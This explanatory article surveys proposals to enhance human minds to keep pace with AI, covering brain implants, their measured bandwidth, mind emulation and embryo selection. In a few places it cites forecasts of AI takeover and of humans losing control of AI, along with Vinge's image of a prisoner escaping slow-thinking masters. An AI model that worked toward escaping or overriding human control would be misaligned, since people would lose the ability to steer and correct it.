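# Upgrading the human brain to keep pace with AI, and whether people could become datacentre-scale minds

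## What does it mean for people to keep pace with AI?

Human enhancement, as an answer to artificial intelligence (AI), is the proposal that people should raise their mental abilities so that machines do not leave them behind. The modest versions involve drugs, genes or a small brain implant. In the most ambitious version, a person moves into computers altogether and grows until a single mind fills a datacentre, a warehouse-sized building of processors where companies train and run AI systems. Scientists and engineers have discussed forms of the idea since at least 1960. As of 2026, investors are funding it, laboratories are working on it, and a first generation of patients has implants, though for medical reasons rather than for enhancement.

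Advocates tend to describe the goal as "keeping up", which can mean three fairly different things. Some of the disagreement about enhancement comes from people using different meanings.

### Output, standing and steering

Keeping pace in output means doing what the most capable AI of the day can do, about as well and about as fast. A contest to prove the same theorem or fix the same broken program would show whether a person keeps pace with the AI.

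Keeping one's standing means still earning a living, or still holding some power, in a world where AI does much of the work. High output helps but is neither necessary nor enough. Pensioners have an income without outproducing anybody, because they are legally entitled to one. An upgraded engineer who equalled the best AI but cost a hundred times as much to run would still lose the job. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, worried about people losing their standing in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he expected truly productive work to become the domain of "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity".

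Steering means understanding enough of what AI is doing to set its aims, check its work and stop it. It is the human side of alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Steering demands less than output because checking work is often easier than producing it. A company board, for example, can dismiss a chief executive whose job none of its members could do. But people cannot keep steering if the gap widens without limit. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, the prisoner gets three years to plan an escape in about a minute and a half of the masters' time.

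So a plan can work in one sense and fail in another. *We have to Upgrade*, a forum post that other writers were linking to by mid-2023, predicts that humans will lose control soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can. It argues that the outcome can be good only if humans become superintelligent too. One commenter replied that the enhancements on offer would not let people keep up for more than "a few weeks or months", because developers would go on improving the AI while the brain stayed much the same. But the commenter still saw some value in the enhancements, because cleverer people might make better decisions at the start, above all about aligning the first AGI systems. The enhancements would then help people steer AI even though they could not match its output for long. Conversely, one person who grew to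 the size of a datacentre might match the output of AI while everybody else lost their standing.

### Three routes

One route is to improve the living brain with drugs, gene editing, electrical stimulation or embryo selection. Its appeal is that nobody has to work out how to build a mind, because the brain already is one. Timing is a large difficulty, because much of the variation in human ability arises in early brain development, as a commenter on *We have to Upgrade* points out. A genetic change might therefore take decades to have any effect on the world.

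Another route is to connect the brain to computers. A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Its throughput is the amount of useful information it carries each second, measured in bits. At low throughput, the computer remains a tool, like a phone that the user controls by thought. With a rich enough connection, the living brain and the hardware might work as one system, a hybrid.

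The remaining route is to run the mind on computers, with no living brain in the system. An emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Making one would probably require a connectome, which is a map of the brain's neurons and their connections, and a good deal of knowledge about how each part behaves. Some proponents prefer gradual replacement, which means swapping the brain's parts for artificial ones, a few at a time, while the person stays awake and functioning. They prefer it because there is no single moment at which an original stops and a copy starts. Philosophers disagree about whether the person would survive either procedure. Much of the dispute is about psychological continuity, the overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character that links a person at one time to a person at another.

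A datacentre-scale mind is a single mind that began as a person and uses as much computing hardware as a large AI datacentre. That hardware can be measured in brain-equivalents, where one brain-equivalent is the computing power that researchers estimate would match one human brain. "Becoming a datacentre" is the extreme case of both joining a brain to computers and running a mind on them. The owner of a hybrid could keep adding hardware until the brain did only a tiny share of the thinking. For an emulation, which runs entirely on computers, more hardware would at least let it run faster or in many copies, and the commenter on *We have to Upgrade* expects that engineers could go on enhancing emulations into "enormous superintelligent human-derived minds". Improving the living brain leads nowhere near this size, since the brain still has to fit in a head. In every case, the comparison is with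 pure AI, meaning a system that contains neither a human brain nor a copy of one.

### From symbiosis to the merge

An early and influential version of the idea was much less ambitious. In 1957 J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who had turned to computing, recorded how he spent the hours he thought of as work. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) reports that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs, and converting the results of six experiments into comparable units so that he could see the answer in seconds. He proposed that machines take over this clerical work while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses and judged the results. He compared this partnership to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other.

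Licklider's 85% figure comes from one man's diary, a sample he admitted was inadequate. Even if machines did all of that 85% instantly, the remaining 15% would still run at human speed, so the partnership would work at most 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7, times as fast as the man alone. Licklider did not expect the partnership to last, because he thought machines would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to build the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He also described such a partnership decaying in some large control systems of his day, where human operators mainly did the jobs that had proved infeasible to automate, an arrangement he refused to call symbiosis.

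In 1993, Vinge listed several paths to greater-than-human intelligence, including AI, computer networks, intimate human-computer interfaces and improvements to biology. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called the path through networks and interfaces intelligence amplification. He thought it was very likely easier than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans, and building on ourselves ought to be simpler than finding out what we are and then making machines that are all of that. Most of the projects he proposed were everyday ones, such as teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments and network access away from a desk, and several came true. But his argument that amplification would be easier has held up poorly. He expected that understanding the mind would be a hard step in building AI, and developers of modern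 AI skipped it by training large networks on data without first working out how a brain thinks.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted human-level AI around 2029 and an effective merger of humans and computers around 2045, according to Fortune (2026). On that schedule, AI would be at or above human level for about 16 years before people caught up by merging with it. Kurzweil favoured using very small machines inside the brain. A company statement from Subsense (2026) quotes him in 2003 preferring "nanobots as brain extenders" to surgical implants, and in 2014 describing a link between the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and a synthetic neocortex "in the cloud".

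Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, and he has described its purpose in ways that shift between the three senses. At its public unveiling, Business Insider reported, Musk feared that AI would surpass people and "we will be left behind"; with a fast enough interface, "we can actually go along for the ride". That phrase is an odd fit for a plan about control, because it casts people as passengers. By August 2024 the long-term goal was closer to output. *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer* (Ma, 2024) described it as better symbiosis with AI through high-volume communication. Musk has since testified in court that the primary objective is AI safety, according to AIChief's *Neuralink's Long-Term Goal*, a brief summary of reporting by The Verge.

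Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described two possible futures for humans in his 2017 blog essay "The Merge". Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, a newsletter essay from about the start of 2024, quotes the passage. Humans could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system) and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or they could work out what a successful merge looks like. Altman's later writing is softer in tone and seems to treat merging more as a consumer choice than as the alternative to fading away. In *The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, the merge "happens slowly", many people live much as before, and some choose to "plug in". The Nation (2026) reports that he wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate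 people".

### The advocates and companies of 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI joined the $252 million seed round of Merge Labs, a research company that Sam Altman co-founded in a personal capacity. OpenAI invested to give people a more direct way to express intent to AI, according to its *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026). Another co-founder, Alex Blania, told the publication Core Memory that a device which helps people use AI to imagine and understand more is "equally important as AGI itself". The lab hopes to read brain activity with ultrasound, helped by proteins that would make neurons easier to detect. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reports that most of the necessary technology does not exist in a usable form, and that no current gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain. Medical trials will come first, and Blania expects the work to take many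 years.

In September 2026, Kurzweil became a product and vision advisor to Subsense, a four-year-old start-up in California. The company plans to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with a cap containing magnetic coils. "Ultimately, we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain," Kurzweil said at the announcement, complaining that external devices slow people's access to AI. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that Subsense had $27 million, had done some experiments on mice and had a non-working mock-up of the cap.

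The brain devices that work in people are medical. Neuralink has implanted its chip in roughly a dozen patients, by Oreskovic's count, and people with paralysis use it to control a computer. Gubailovsky reported for the Russian magazine TechInsider that a participant in a newer trial, for people who have lost their speech, called up the AI agent Grok by thought, gave it a task, and telephoned his wife in a synthesised voice. Paradromics (2026), a competitor, speaks of advancing human capability but is currently working on restoring speech. These devices are valuable to patients, but they bring them closer to what other people can already do by typing and talking, which is some way short of what AI can do.

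The case for going further rests mainly on the lack of a better plan. Hyperdimensional argued that augmenting the brain is "likely the only way" to keep up with the flood of information and invention that AI will release, but admitted that nobody knows whether it would be enough. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has proposed merging as a way for people to stay in control. FAI's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, questions this framing, observing that advocates describe crossing human limits both as a test of survival and as fate. Musk seems less sure that people need to keep pace at all. He had long used the image of humanity as a bootloader for machine intelligence as a warning, but in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence*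 (2026), he suggested that humanity might count as a success if it spread superintelligence beyond Earth.

### What people would have to keep pace with

Keeping pace with AI means keeping up with systems that are still improving, partly because of AI itself. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in the autumn of 2026 that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes this to mean that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7 times (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of so large an effect by November 2026 below 4%.

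In their revised forecast of 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their simpler methods give dates up to about a year apart. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste" points to July or September 2027, Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research it has automated point to late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI helps them point to mid-2028.

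There are reasons to be cautious about the exact dates. The group published in a hurry and warns of possible modelling errors. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and many others are sceptical.

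A delay of a few years would not be enough for most enhancement plans, however. *We have to Upgrade* guessed that a real upgrade was about 15 years away and that people had about six years of control left, a shortfall of nine years with wide margins on both numbers. One commenter put the chance of an upgrade within 15 years at essentially zero. Even if 15 years is right and AI progress merely holds at twice its old rate, AI would have made 30 years' worth of progress at the old rate by the time the first upgraded person was ready.

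Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a halt to AI development, reject such a race outright. Proponents who accept the arithmetic can try to slow AI down, and Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause for other reasons. Proponents can instead hope that advanced AI will do the science and deliver the upgrade quickly, perhaps through emulation. But people would then have to steer an AI more capable than themselves before they received the upgrade meant to let them steer it.

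## How much information can pass between a brain and a computer?

Most of the case for joining brains to computers rests on a complaint about speed. Musk has said, "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow." Zheng and Meister, two Caltech neuroscientists who quote him in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), think the complaint is mistaken. Musk believes that thought runs quickly inside the head but leaves slowly through the hands and mouth, so a wire that bypassed them would let people exchange ideas with AI much faster. That would require both a wider channel between brain and computer and a faster stream of thought to send through it. The evidence that engineers can build the channel is much more encouraging than the evidence that the faster stream exists.

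### From a firing neuron to a cursor or a word

Neurons signal one another with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. An electrode close enough to a neuron detects each spike as a tiny change in voltage. Neuralink's implant has more than 1,000 electrodes on threads thinner than a human hair, according to Medical Design & Development's *Musk Says Neuralink Will Begin 'High-Volume' Production of Brain Implants*. To let users move a cursor, the threads go into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Many university trials use an older device called the Utah array, a chip a few millimetres wide with about 100 stiff needles.

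The implant then discards nearly all of the signal. If each of 1,000 electrodes takes 20,000 ten-bit measurements a second, together they produce 200 million bits per second, roughly a hundred times what a Bluetooth link can carry. So the chip detects spikes by their sharp shape and sends only those, in small digital packets, to a phone or computer, according to an account of the device by the investment firm Social Capital.

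A program called a decoder turns the spikes into commands. It first needs about 20 minutes of calibration. The user imagines movements, such as squeezing a hand, while the software matches firing patterns to intentions. In a simple decoder, the cursor's sideways speed is a weighted sum of the recent spike counts from all the electrodes, and calibration sets the weights. The decoder moves the cursor dozens of times a second. The user watches the cursor and corrects its course, much as people do with a mouse, so even a fairly inaccurate decoder can be useful.

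For speech, surgeons place the electrodes where the brain controls the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx, and the participant tries to talk. A common kind of decoder estimates which speech sound the person is attempting at each moment. A language model then picks the most likely sequence of words, and the computer displays the text or reads it aloud in a synthetic voice. English is predictable enough that the language model can often correct sounds the decoder got wrong.

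All of this is harder because the signal changes from day to day. Electrodes shift slightly and neurons drop in and out of range, so a decoder that worked on Monday gets worse during the week. Neuralink's participants used to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating. In October 2026 the company described training software on more than 50,000 hours of its participants' brain recordings, most of them unlabelled, to find the patterns that persist while individual signals drift. Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, reports that some participants now need about ten minutes of calibration a week. In one experiment, a decoder calibrated about 20 months earlier still worked.

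The hardware can also last for years. *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* (Hahn et al., 2026) reviewed 20 years of trials and found that most of the Utah arrays in 14 people kept detecting intended movements, some for as long as 7.3 years.

### Why writing is harder than reading

A decoder can read from the brain without anyone understanding the neurons involved. It needs only a reliable association between spikes and intentions, and the user corrects for errors by watching the screen. Writing into the brain takes much more knowledge because it means causing the right activity. A pulse of current activates many of the cells and fibres near the electrode's tip at once, though they would normally fire at different times and for different reasons. There is also no cursor to show errors, and researchers mostly find out whether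 a message arrived by asking the person what they felt.

Brain stimulation works best in areas that scientists have already mapped. In one strip of cortex, neighbouring patches correspond to neighbouring patches of skin, so a pulse in the right spot can feel like a touch on a particular finger. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) cites a trial in which such signals improved a participant's control of a robotic arm.

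Implants for vision have been less successful. Some blind people have lost the light-sensitive cells of the retina but still have the nerve cells that carry signals onward, and several companies built implants that use camera images to stimulate those nerve cells. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that after decades of effort all the implanted patients were still legally blind. They blame the data rate, because the electrodes could supply far less data than the visual system normally receives from an image. They would rather have a computer recognise the scene and describe it aloud.

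For a skill, there may be no file to write at all. Jiang takes piano playing as an example. A pattern of brain activity copied from one pianist to another would have to fit the second pianist's hands, muscle control, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes, none of which match the first pianist's. Riding a bicycle is similar, because balance depends on a loop that runs through the brain, the body and the bicycle. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up practice by giving richer feedback, but that the learner would still have to practise. Facts and abstract concepts might be different, and Jiang leaves them open. (Whether it would be safe to let an AI do the writing is a separate problem.)

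### The records of 2026

A Neuralink participant known as P15 reached 11.32 bits per second, the highest figure for cursor control. Łysoń reports that three participants beat the company's previous record of 10.39. In the usual test, a computer lights up one square in a grid, and the participant moves the cursor there and selects it. The score is the information in each selection, roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of squares, multiplied by the net number of correct selections (correct minus wrong) per second. On a grid of 900 squares, for example, each correct selection is worth about 9.8 bits, so a score of 11.32 would take about 69 net correct selections a minute.

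Neuralink says this beats most able-bodied people. The company puts ordinary mouse users at 8 to 10 bits per second, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). A separate laboratory study, *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, measured about 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for mouse users and under 0.5 for the Brainfingers interface. It used a different test, though, and Antipov warns in *Рекорд мозга* (2026) that laboratories vary both the task and the way they count. The best implant users probably now point about as well as somebody with a mouse.

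Neuralink reported on 28 October that one participant with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body, reached 75 words a minute in the first week of using its speech system. The system chose from a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got 5.8% of the participant's words wrong. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (2026), in *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破*, notes that the company has not said what the task was. That matters because reading out prompted sentences is easier than conversation. Neuralink plans to enrol about six people, and the trial's main purpose is to count adverse events over 12 months, with speed of speech as a secondary measure.

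University teams had reached similar speeds three years earlier. In 2023, a Stanford team reached 62 words a minute with 23.8% of words wrong, and a team at the University of California, San Francisco reached 78 words a minute, according to the commentator 老孙去也 (2026) in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*. Speed has hardly changed since then, but accuracy seems to have improved a lot.

The most convincing evidence that a speech implant works in ordinary life is a peer-reviewed trial from the University of California, Davis, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. A man with ALS used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months, or about six and a half hours a day, and produced over 180,000 sentences. On prompted sentences, the system got 99.2% of words right. Trained family members can start it without a researcher present, and he works full time (also reported in Constantin, 2026,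 *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*). In September, Paradromics announced that its first participant had moved from copying set sentences to choosing her own words. The company says she used the system to talk to her grandchildren on a live phone call.

Zheng and Meister use a figure of about one bit per character for the information in English, because a reader who has seen the start of a sentence can usually guess most of what follows. At five characters a word, the Neuralink result of 75 words a minute comes to 75 × 5 ÷ 60, or 6.25 bits per second. Counting the space after each word as a sixth character gives 7.5. The Neuralink rate is therefore about 7 bits per second, roughly half that of ordinary talking.

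The table compares the speeds of several activities, counting five characters as one word. The slowest entry is a system that turns attempted finger movements into typing, described in Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. The reading speed is typical of an adult reading silently.

| Activity | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing by attempted finger movements (best of two participants) | 22 words a minute | 1.8 |
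| Speaking through Neuralink's implant (one participant) | 75 words a minute | 6.3 |
| Expert typing on a keyboard | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Moving a cursor by implant (Neuralink's record) | random targets | 11.3 |
| Talking clearly to an audience | 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Silent reading | about 240 words a minute | 20 |

The cursor figure differs slightly from the others because a computer picks the target at random and shows it on the screen. The participant is sending back that target rather than expressing a thought of their own.

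### The argument that people run at ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister noticed that figures of this size turn up almost everywhere. They calculate the rate from how many different outcomes a person could have produced in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task. For example, they ignore how hard a typist hits a key, because it does not change the text. Meister described the rate to The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second.

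Typing and talking may be slow because muscles are slow, so researchers looked for tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. Competitors in blindfolded speedcubing study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold, and solve it from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so specifying one takes 65 bits. In one recent world record, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits per second with hardly any movement. Memory contests yield similar numbers. One champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second. Another memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second.

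The senses carry far more information. A single cone, one of the colour-sensitive cells in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and each eye has 6 million of them, which makes about 1.6 billion bits per second. That is around 100 million times more than the person acts on. The optic nerve has about a million fibres and could carry up to 100 million bits per second, assuming 50 spikes a second per fibre and two bits a spike. Zheng and Meister describe an "outer brain" that handles fast streams of sensation and movement in parallel, and feeds an "inner brain" that makes a few decisions one at a time.

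They do not know why the inner brain is so slow. People seem able to follow only one train of thought at once, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. But simulated circuits of 2,000 neurons can make simple decisions, and hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. One suggestion is that human thought may have inherited its design from the first nervous systems, which steered animals towards food and had to pick one direction at a time.

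If the figure is right, someone who absorbed ten bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in less than four gigabytes. A home internet connection of 100 million bits per second could deliver that in about five minutes.

Many people first object that experience feels far richer than this. Zheng and Meister reply that the richness is partly an illusion, because people see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze and fill in the rest by looking around. Readers can check this by fixing their eyes on one letter and trying to name the letters several places away. Others object that the brain might absorb a great deal unconsciously. Zheng and Meister consider an experiment in which scientists raised kittens among vertical stripes and found changes in the wiring of their visual cortex. They calculate that the kittens' brains needed to learn only about three bits. They concede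 that the general objection can't be tested, because any test has to rely on behaviour.

Their definition of noise is easier to criticise. A speaker's tone can turn a compliment into an insult, but it counts for nothing if the task is to produce a transcript. A violinist's bowing would count for very little if the task were to play the right notes. Jiang similarly points out that a single decision to turn one face of a Rubik's cube sets off many finely timed finger movements, and that the measure includes only the decision.

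Zheng and Meister answer most objections by saying they are too small to explain a factor of at least a million. By that standard, even a tenfold discrepancy is "nothing dramatic". This is reasonable in neuroscience, but it makes the argument less useful against Musk than it looks, because a person who could communicate ten times faster would gain a great deal even though the paradox would barely shrink. The evidence counts heavily against an interface that carries a million bits per second of human thought, but much less against one that carries 50.

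### Is the limit in the channel or in the thinking?

Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about ten bits per second, and wrote that he might as well use a telephone. In August 2024, Musk said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*) that he expected 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million in about five years.

So far the records fit the neuroscientists' prediction better. In 2017 the best participant in a Stanford trial reached 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, had reached 9.51 by 2024, and the 2026 record is 11.32. The record grew about 2.6 times in seven years, then by 19% in roughly two. To reach a million bits per second by 2029, it would have to grow about 88,000 times.

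Arbaugh's case also suggests that the number of working electrodes did not limit his performance. Most of the threads in his implant had slipped out of place, and ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* puts the share of working electrodes at about 15%, or around 150. With those, he reached 84% of today's record. The comparison is rough, because participants differ in practice and talent and the software has improved since.

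The records could level off near ten bits per second even if thought itself can go faster. Nearly all of these systems read the motor cortex, where the signals are commands for a hand or a tongue, and commands for a hand probably come about as fast as a hand can move. The cursor test also requires the participant to notice a target, which takes time however good the implant is. Neuralink has begun to move away from copying the hand. With its newer "teleporting" cursor, the decoder predicts the target and the cursor jumps straight to it.

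Jiang doubts that a much faster, hidden stream of intentions exists, partly on evolutionary grounds. Mammals' brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet their main rhythms run at similar speeds, perhaps because mammals' muscles also work at similar speeds. If so, the brain's speed is matched to the body's, and a mind that formed intentions a hundred times faster would need a different kind of brain. But Jiang points out that every existing estimate comes from people acting through ordinary bodies on fixed tasks, so the speed of any hidden stream remains an empirical question.

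A wider channel also makes it difficult to decide what counts as the user's message. A sensitive enough implant could pick up words that a person is reading silently, considering and rejecting, or trying not to think about. Such information helps a computer predict what the person wants, but it becomes communication only when the person recognises and approves it. Jiang expects that approval to become the bottleneck as decoders improve.

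Paradromics' *Clinical Study* page advertises more than 200 bits per second for its device, 10 to 20 times what the company says Neuralink's trials have shown. That figure is the rate at which the device collects information in a benchmark, and nobody has used the device to express their own thoughts at that rate.

Everyday use shows a similar pattern. The Davis participant produced 180,000 sentences over 3,800 hours of use, or about 47 an hour. If they averaged ten words each, his output was roughly 0.7 bits per second, well below the system's capacity. He was also listening, reading and thinking during those hours.

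Researchers could settle the matter by recording from brain areas that handle meaning or planning and counting how many choices per second a person can make and still endorse. A sustained rate of 50 or 100 choices per second would show that the hands and mouth had been what limited the rate. No published result in humans is close to that.

An interface that carried only ten bits per second could still be worth having, because it would free the hands and could shorten the delay between wanting something and getting it. Ten bits are also enough to pick one option out of 1,024, so a person whose computer offered good options could direct a lot of work with very little data. That would help people steer AI more than it would help them match its output, and a fast system may lose much of its speed if it has to wait for a person.

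### What might widen the channel

The most direct way to pass more information is to add electrodes. Neuralink's current clinical implants have 1,024, and McGill's *2026 Annual Report* gives the company's targets as more than 3,000 in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and 25,000 in 2028. Even 25,000 electrodes would be only one for every several hundred thousand neurons in the cortex. Jiang expects the extra signals to bring fewer mistakes, smoother movement and finer sensations. A robotic arm, for example, needs continuous control of direction, force and grip, which a few channels cannot supply. But Jiang doubts that the rate of meaningful expression would grow in proportion to the number of signals.

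Ultrasound might cover far more of the brain without putting wires into it. It usually tracks blood flow, which rises in an active region a second or two after the neurons fire. It can therefore show which regions are active, but it is poor at following individual spikes. The skull also weakens and distorts the sound. The proteins that Merge Labs hopes to add to neurons might avoid the blood-flow delay. Focused ultrasound can also alter neural activity, so one device might eventually both record activity and change it.

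The third idea is to grow the connection from living neurons. Engineers would place the neurons on a chip, where electronics or light could control them, and let them extend their fibres into the brain. Science Corporation, a company founded by Neuralink's former president Max Hodak, is working on this. One neuron can form a thousand or more connections, so a million of them might make a billion, far more than any bundle of wires could. The engineers would have little control over where the fibres went. The brain would have to learn to use the new cells, perhaps over months, as it would a new sense. The cells would also have to survive and avoid attack by the immune system.

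None of these would help much if the internal states of a brain and a computer were so different that neither could use the other's.

### Could brain states and network states translate?

Beren Millidge, who has worked on both neuroscience and machine learning, thinks translating between a brain and an AI model could turn out to be easy. He explains why in *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, an essay he wrote when GPT-4 was the leading model and labels as much more speculative than his earlier posts. He argues that the cortex and a large AI model are both big networks that learn by finding structure in masses of data, and that such networks tend to represent the world in similar ways. If so, a thought in one has a counterpart in the other, and he suspects that the mapping between them is "mostly linear".

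The state of a brain or an artificial network is a long list of numbers, which are firing rates in the brain and activations in the network. In a linear map, every number on one list is a weighted sum of the numbers on the other. Such maps are simple to fit. Translating 1,000 electrode readings into a network state of 4,000 numbers takes 4 million weights, which a computer can find from a few thousand paired examples if the data are clean. Even a million readings would need only about a million examples, which would take 12 days to collect at one a second. On Millidge's view, then, the one fundamental bottleneck is the bandwidth for reading and writing, and people could download skills and share memories if that limit were removed.

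Jiang's main evidence comes from artificial networks. Users of image generators often make small add-on adjustments to a model, each for a particular style or subject. They can add several together in chosen proportions and get mostly the result they expect, as they should if the model's representations are close to linear. Brain studies offer some support as well. Neuroscientists regularly use weighted sums of a language model's internal numbers to predict a listener's brain scan, and the predictions are much better than chance, though far from complete. Jiang also mentions systems that recover the meaning of language a person hears or imagines.

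Results from implants are less encouraging. If brains shared a simple common code, recordings from many people should help decode a new person's brain activity. Neuralink wants to build a shared layer of this kind, which it calls an "API for the motor cortex" (an API is a standard way for programs to connect to a system), but Łysoń reports that models trained on pooled data from several participants have not yet improved live control. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025) trained a single model on 2,000 hours of recordings from monkeys and people. The additional data did not improve results on some tasks, and the model performed poorly with inputs and outputs unlike those in its final round of training.

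These failures do not refute Millidge. Each implant samples a different handful of neurons, so two brains could share a code that nobody can see through 1,000 electrodes. The motor cortex is also an odd place to look for concepts. But here too, a map that predicts a thought well could still be useless for causing one. A map from a billion neurons to 4,000 numbers discards most of the detail, so a vast number of different brain states give the same result, and an engineer who knows the 4,000 numbers still doesn't know which of those states to create.

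Yudkowsky and Soares raise a more basic problem in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that screens already bring information from the internet into the brain, and that the visual system is very good at absorbing words. To beat reading, an interface would have to connect the information it delivers to the person's existing beliefs, skills and half-formed assumptions, and scientists are a long way from decoding the "data format" in which the brain holds any of these.

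Reading from a screen provides a strong argument against the claim that bandwidth is the only fundamental bottleneck. The optic nerve can already carry up to 100 million bits per second into the brain, but a reader takes in only about 20 bits per second. Millidge's best reply would be that a screen delivers information in the wrong form. The brain has to turn patterns of light into letters, letters into words and words into meaning, whereas an implant could supply the meaning directly. That might save a lot of work if the conversion is the slow part. But Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the slow part is fitting a new idea in with everything else a person knows, and delivering the idea sooner wouldn't speed that up.

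Nobody has shown which of these is right, and finding out would require working out much of the data format first. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that AI developers might use partial discoveries from that work to build better machines before biologists had finished the interface.

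## Can the biological brain itself be made much more capable?

If thinking is slower than the connection between brain and computer, improving the brain might help more than improving the connection. It would also avoid having to work out the brain's "data format", because a child born with greater ability would learn in the ordinary way. Proposals range from choosing among embryos to grafting on extra brain tissue. Embryo selection has the best-developed estimates of how much intelligence it would add, and the estimated gains are modest.

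### The arithmetic of embryo selection

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, and the parents choose which to implant. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score. The score adds up thousands or millions of common genetic variants, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with intelligence test results in large groups of people. Parents who want a cleverer child pick the embryo with the highest score.

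The average benefit follows from a short formula:

*expected gain = expected maximum of n draws × spread of predicted scores among siblings*

The expected maximum is how far above average the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve tends to be, in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread). It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

The spread depends on how accurately the score predicts IQ. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so if a score explains a share *v* of the variance in IQ, its predictions have a standard deviation of 15 × √*v* across the population. Siblings have only half the population's genetic variance, so for embryos from the same parents the predictions have a standard deviation of 15 × √(*v*/2).

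*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) assumes a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among siblings. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would then gain 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. But a standard deviation of 7.5 requires a genetic score that explains half the variance in IQ, and no existing score comes close. A score that explains 10%, about the best that researchers had published until recently, gives a standard deviation of 3.4 and a gain of about 5 points.

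| Share of IQ variance explained | Spread among siblings | Gain from 5 embryos | Gain from 10 | Gain from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 14% | 4.0 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 19% | 4.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

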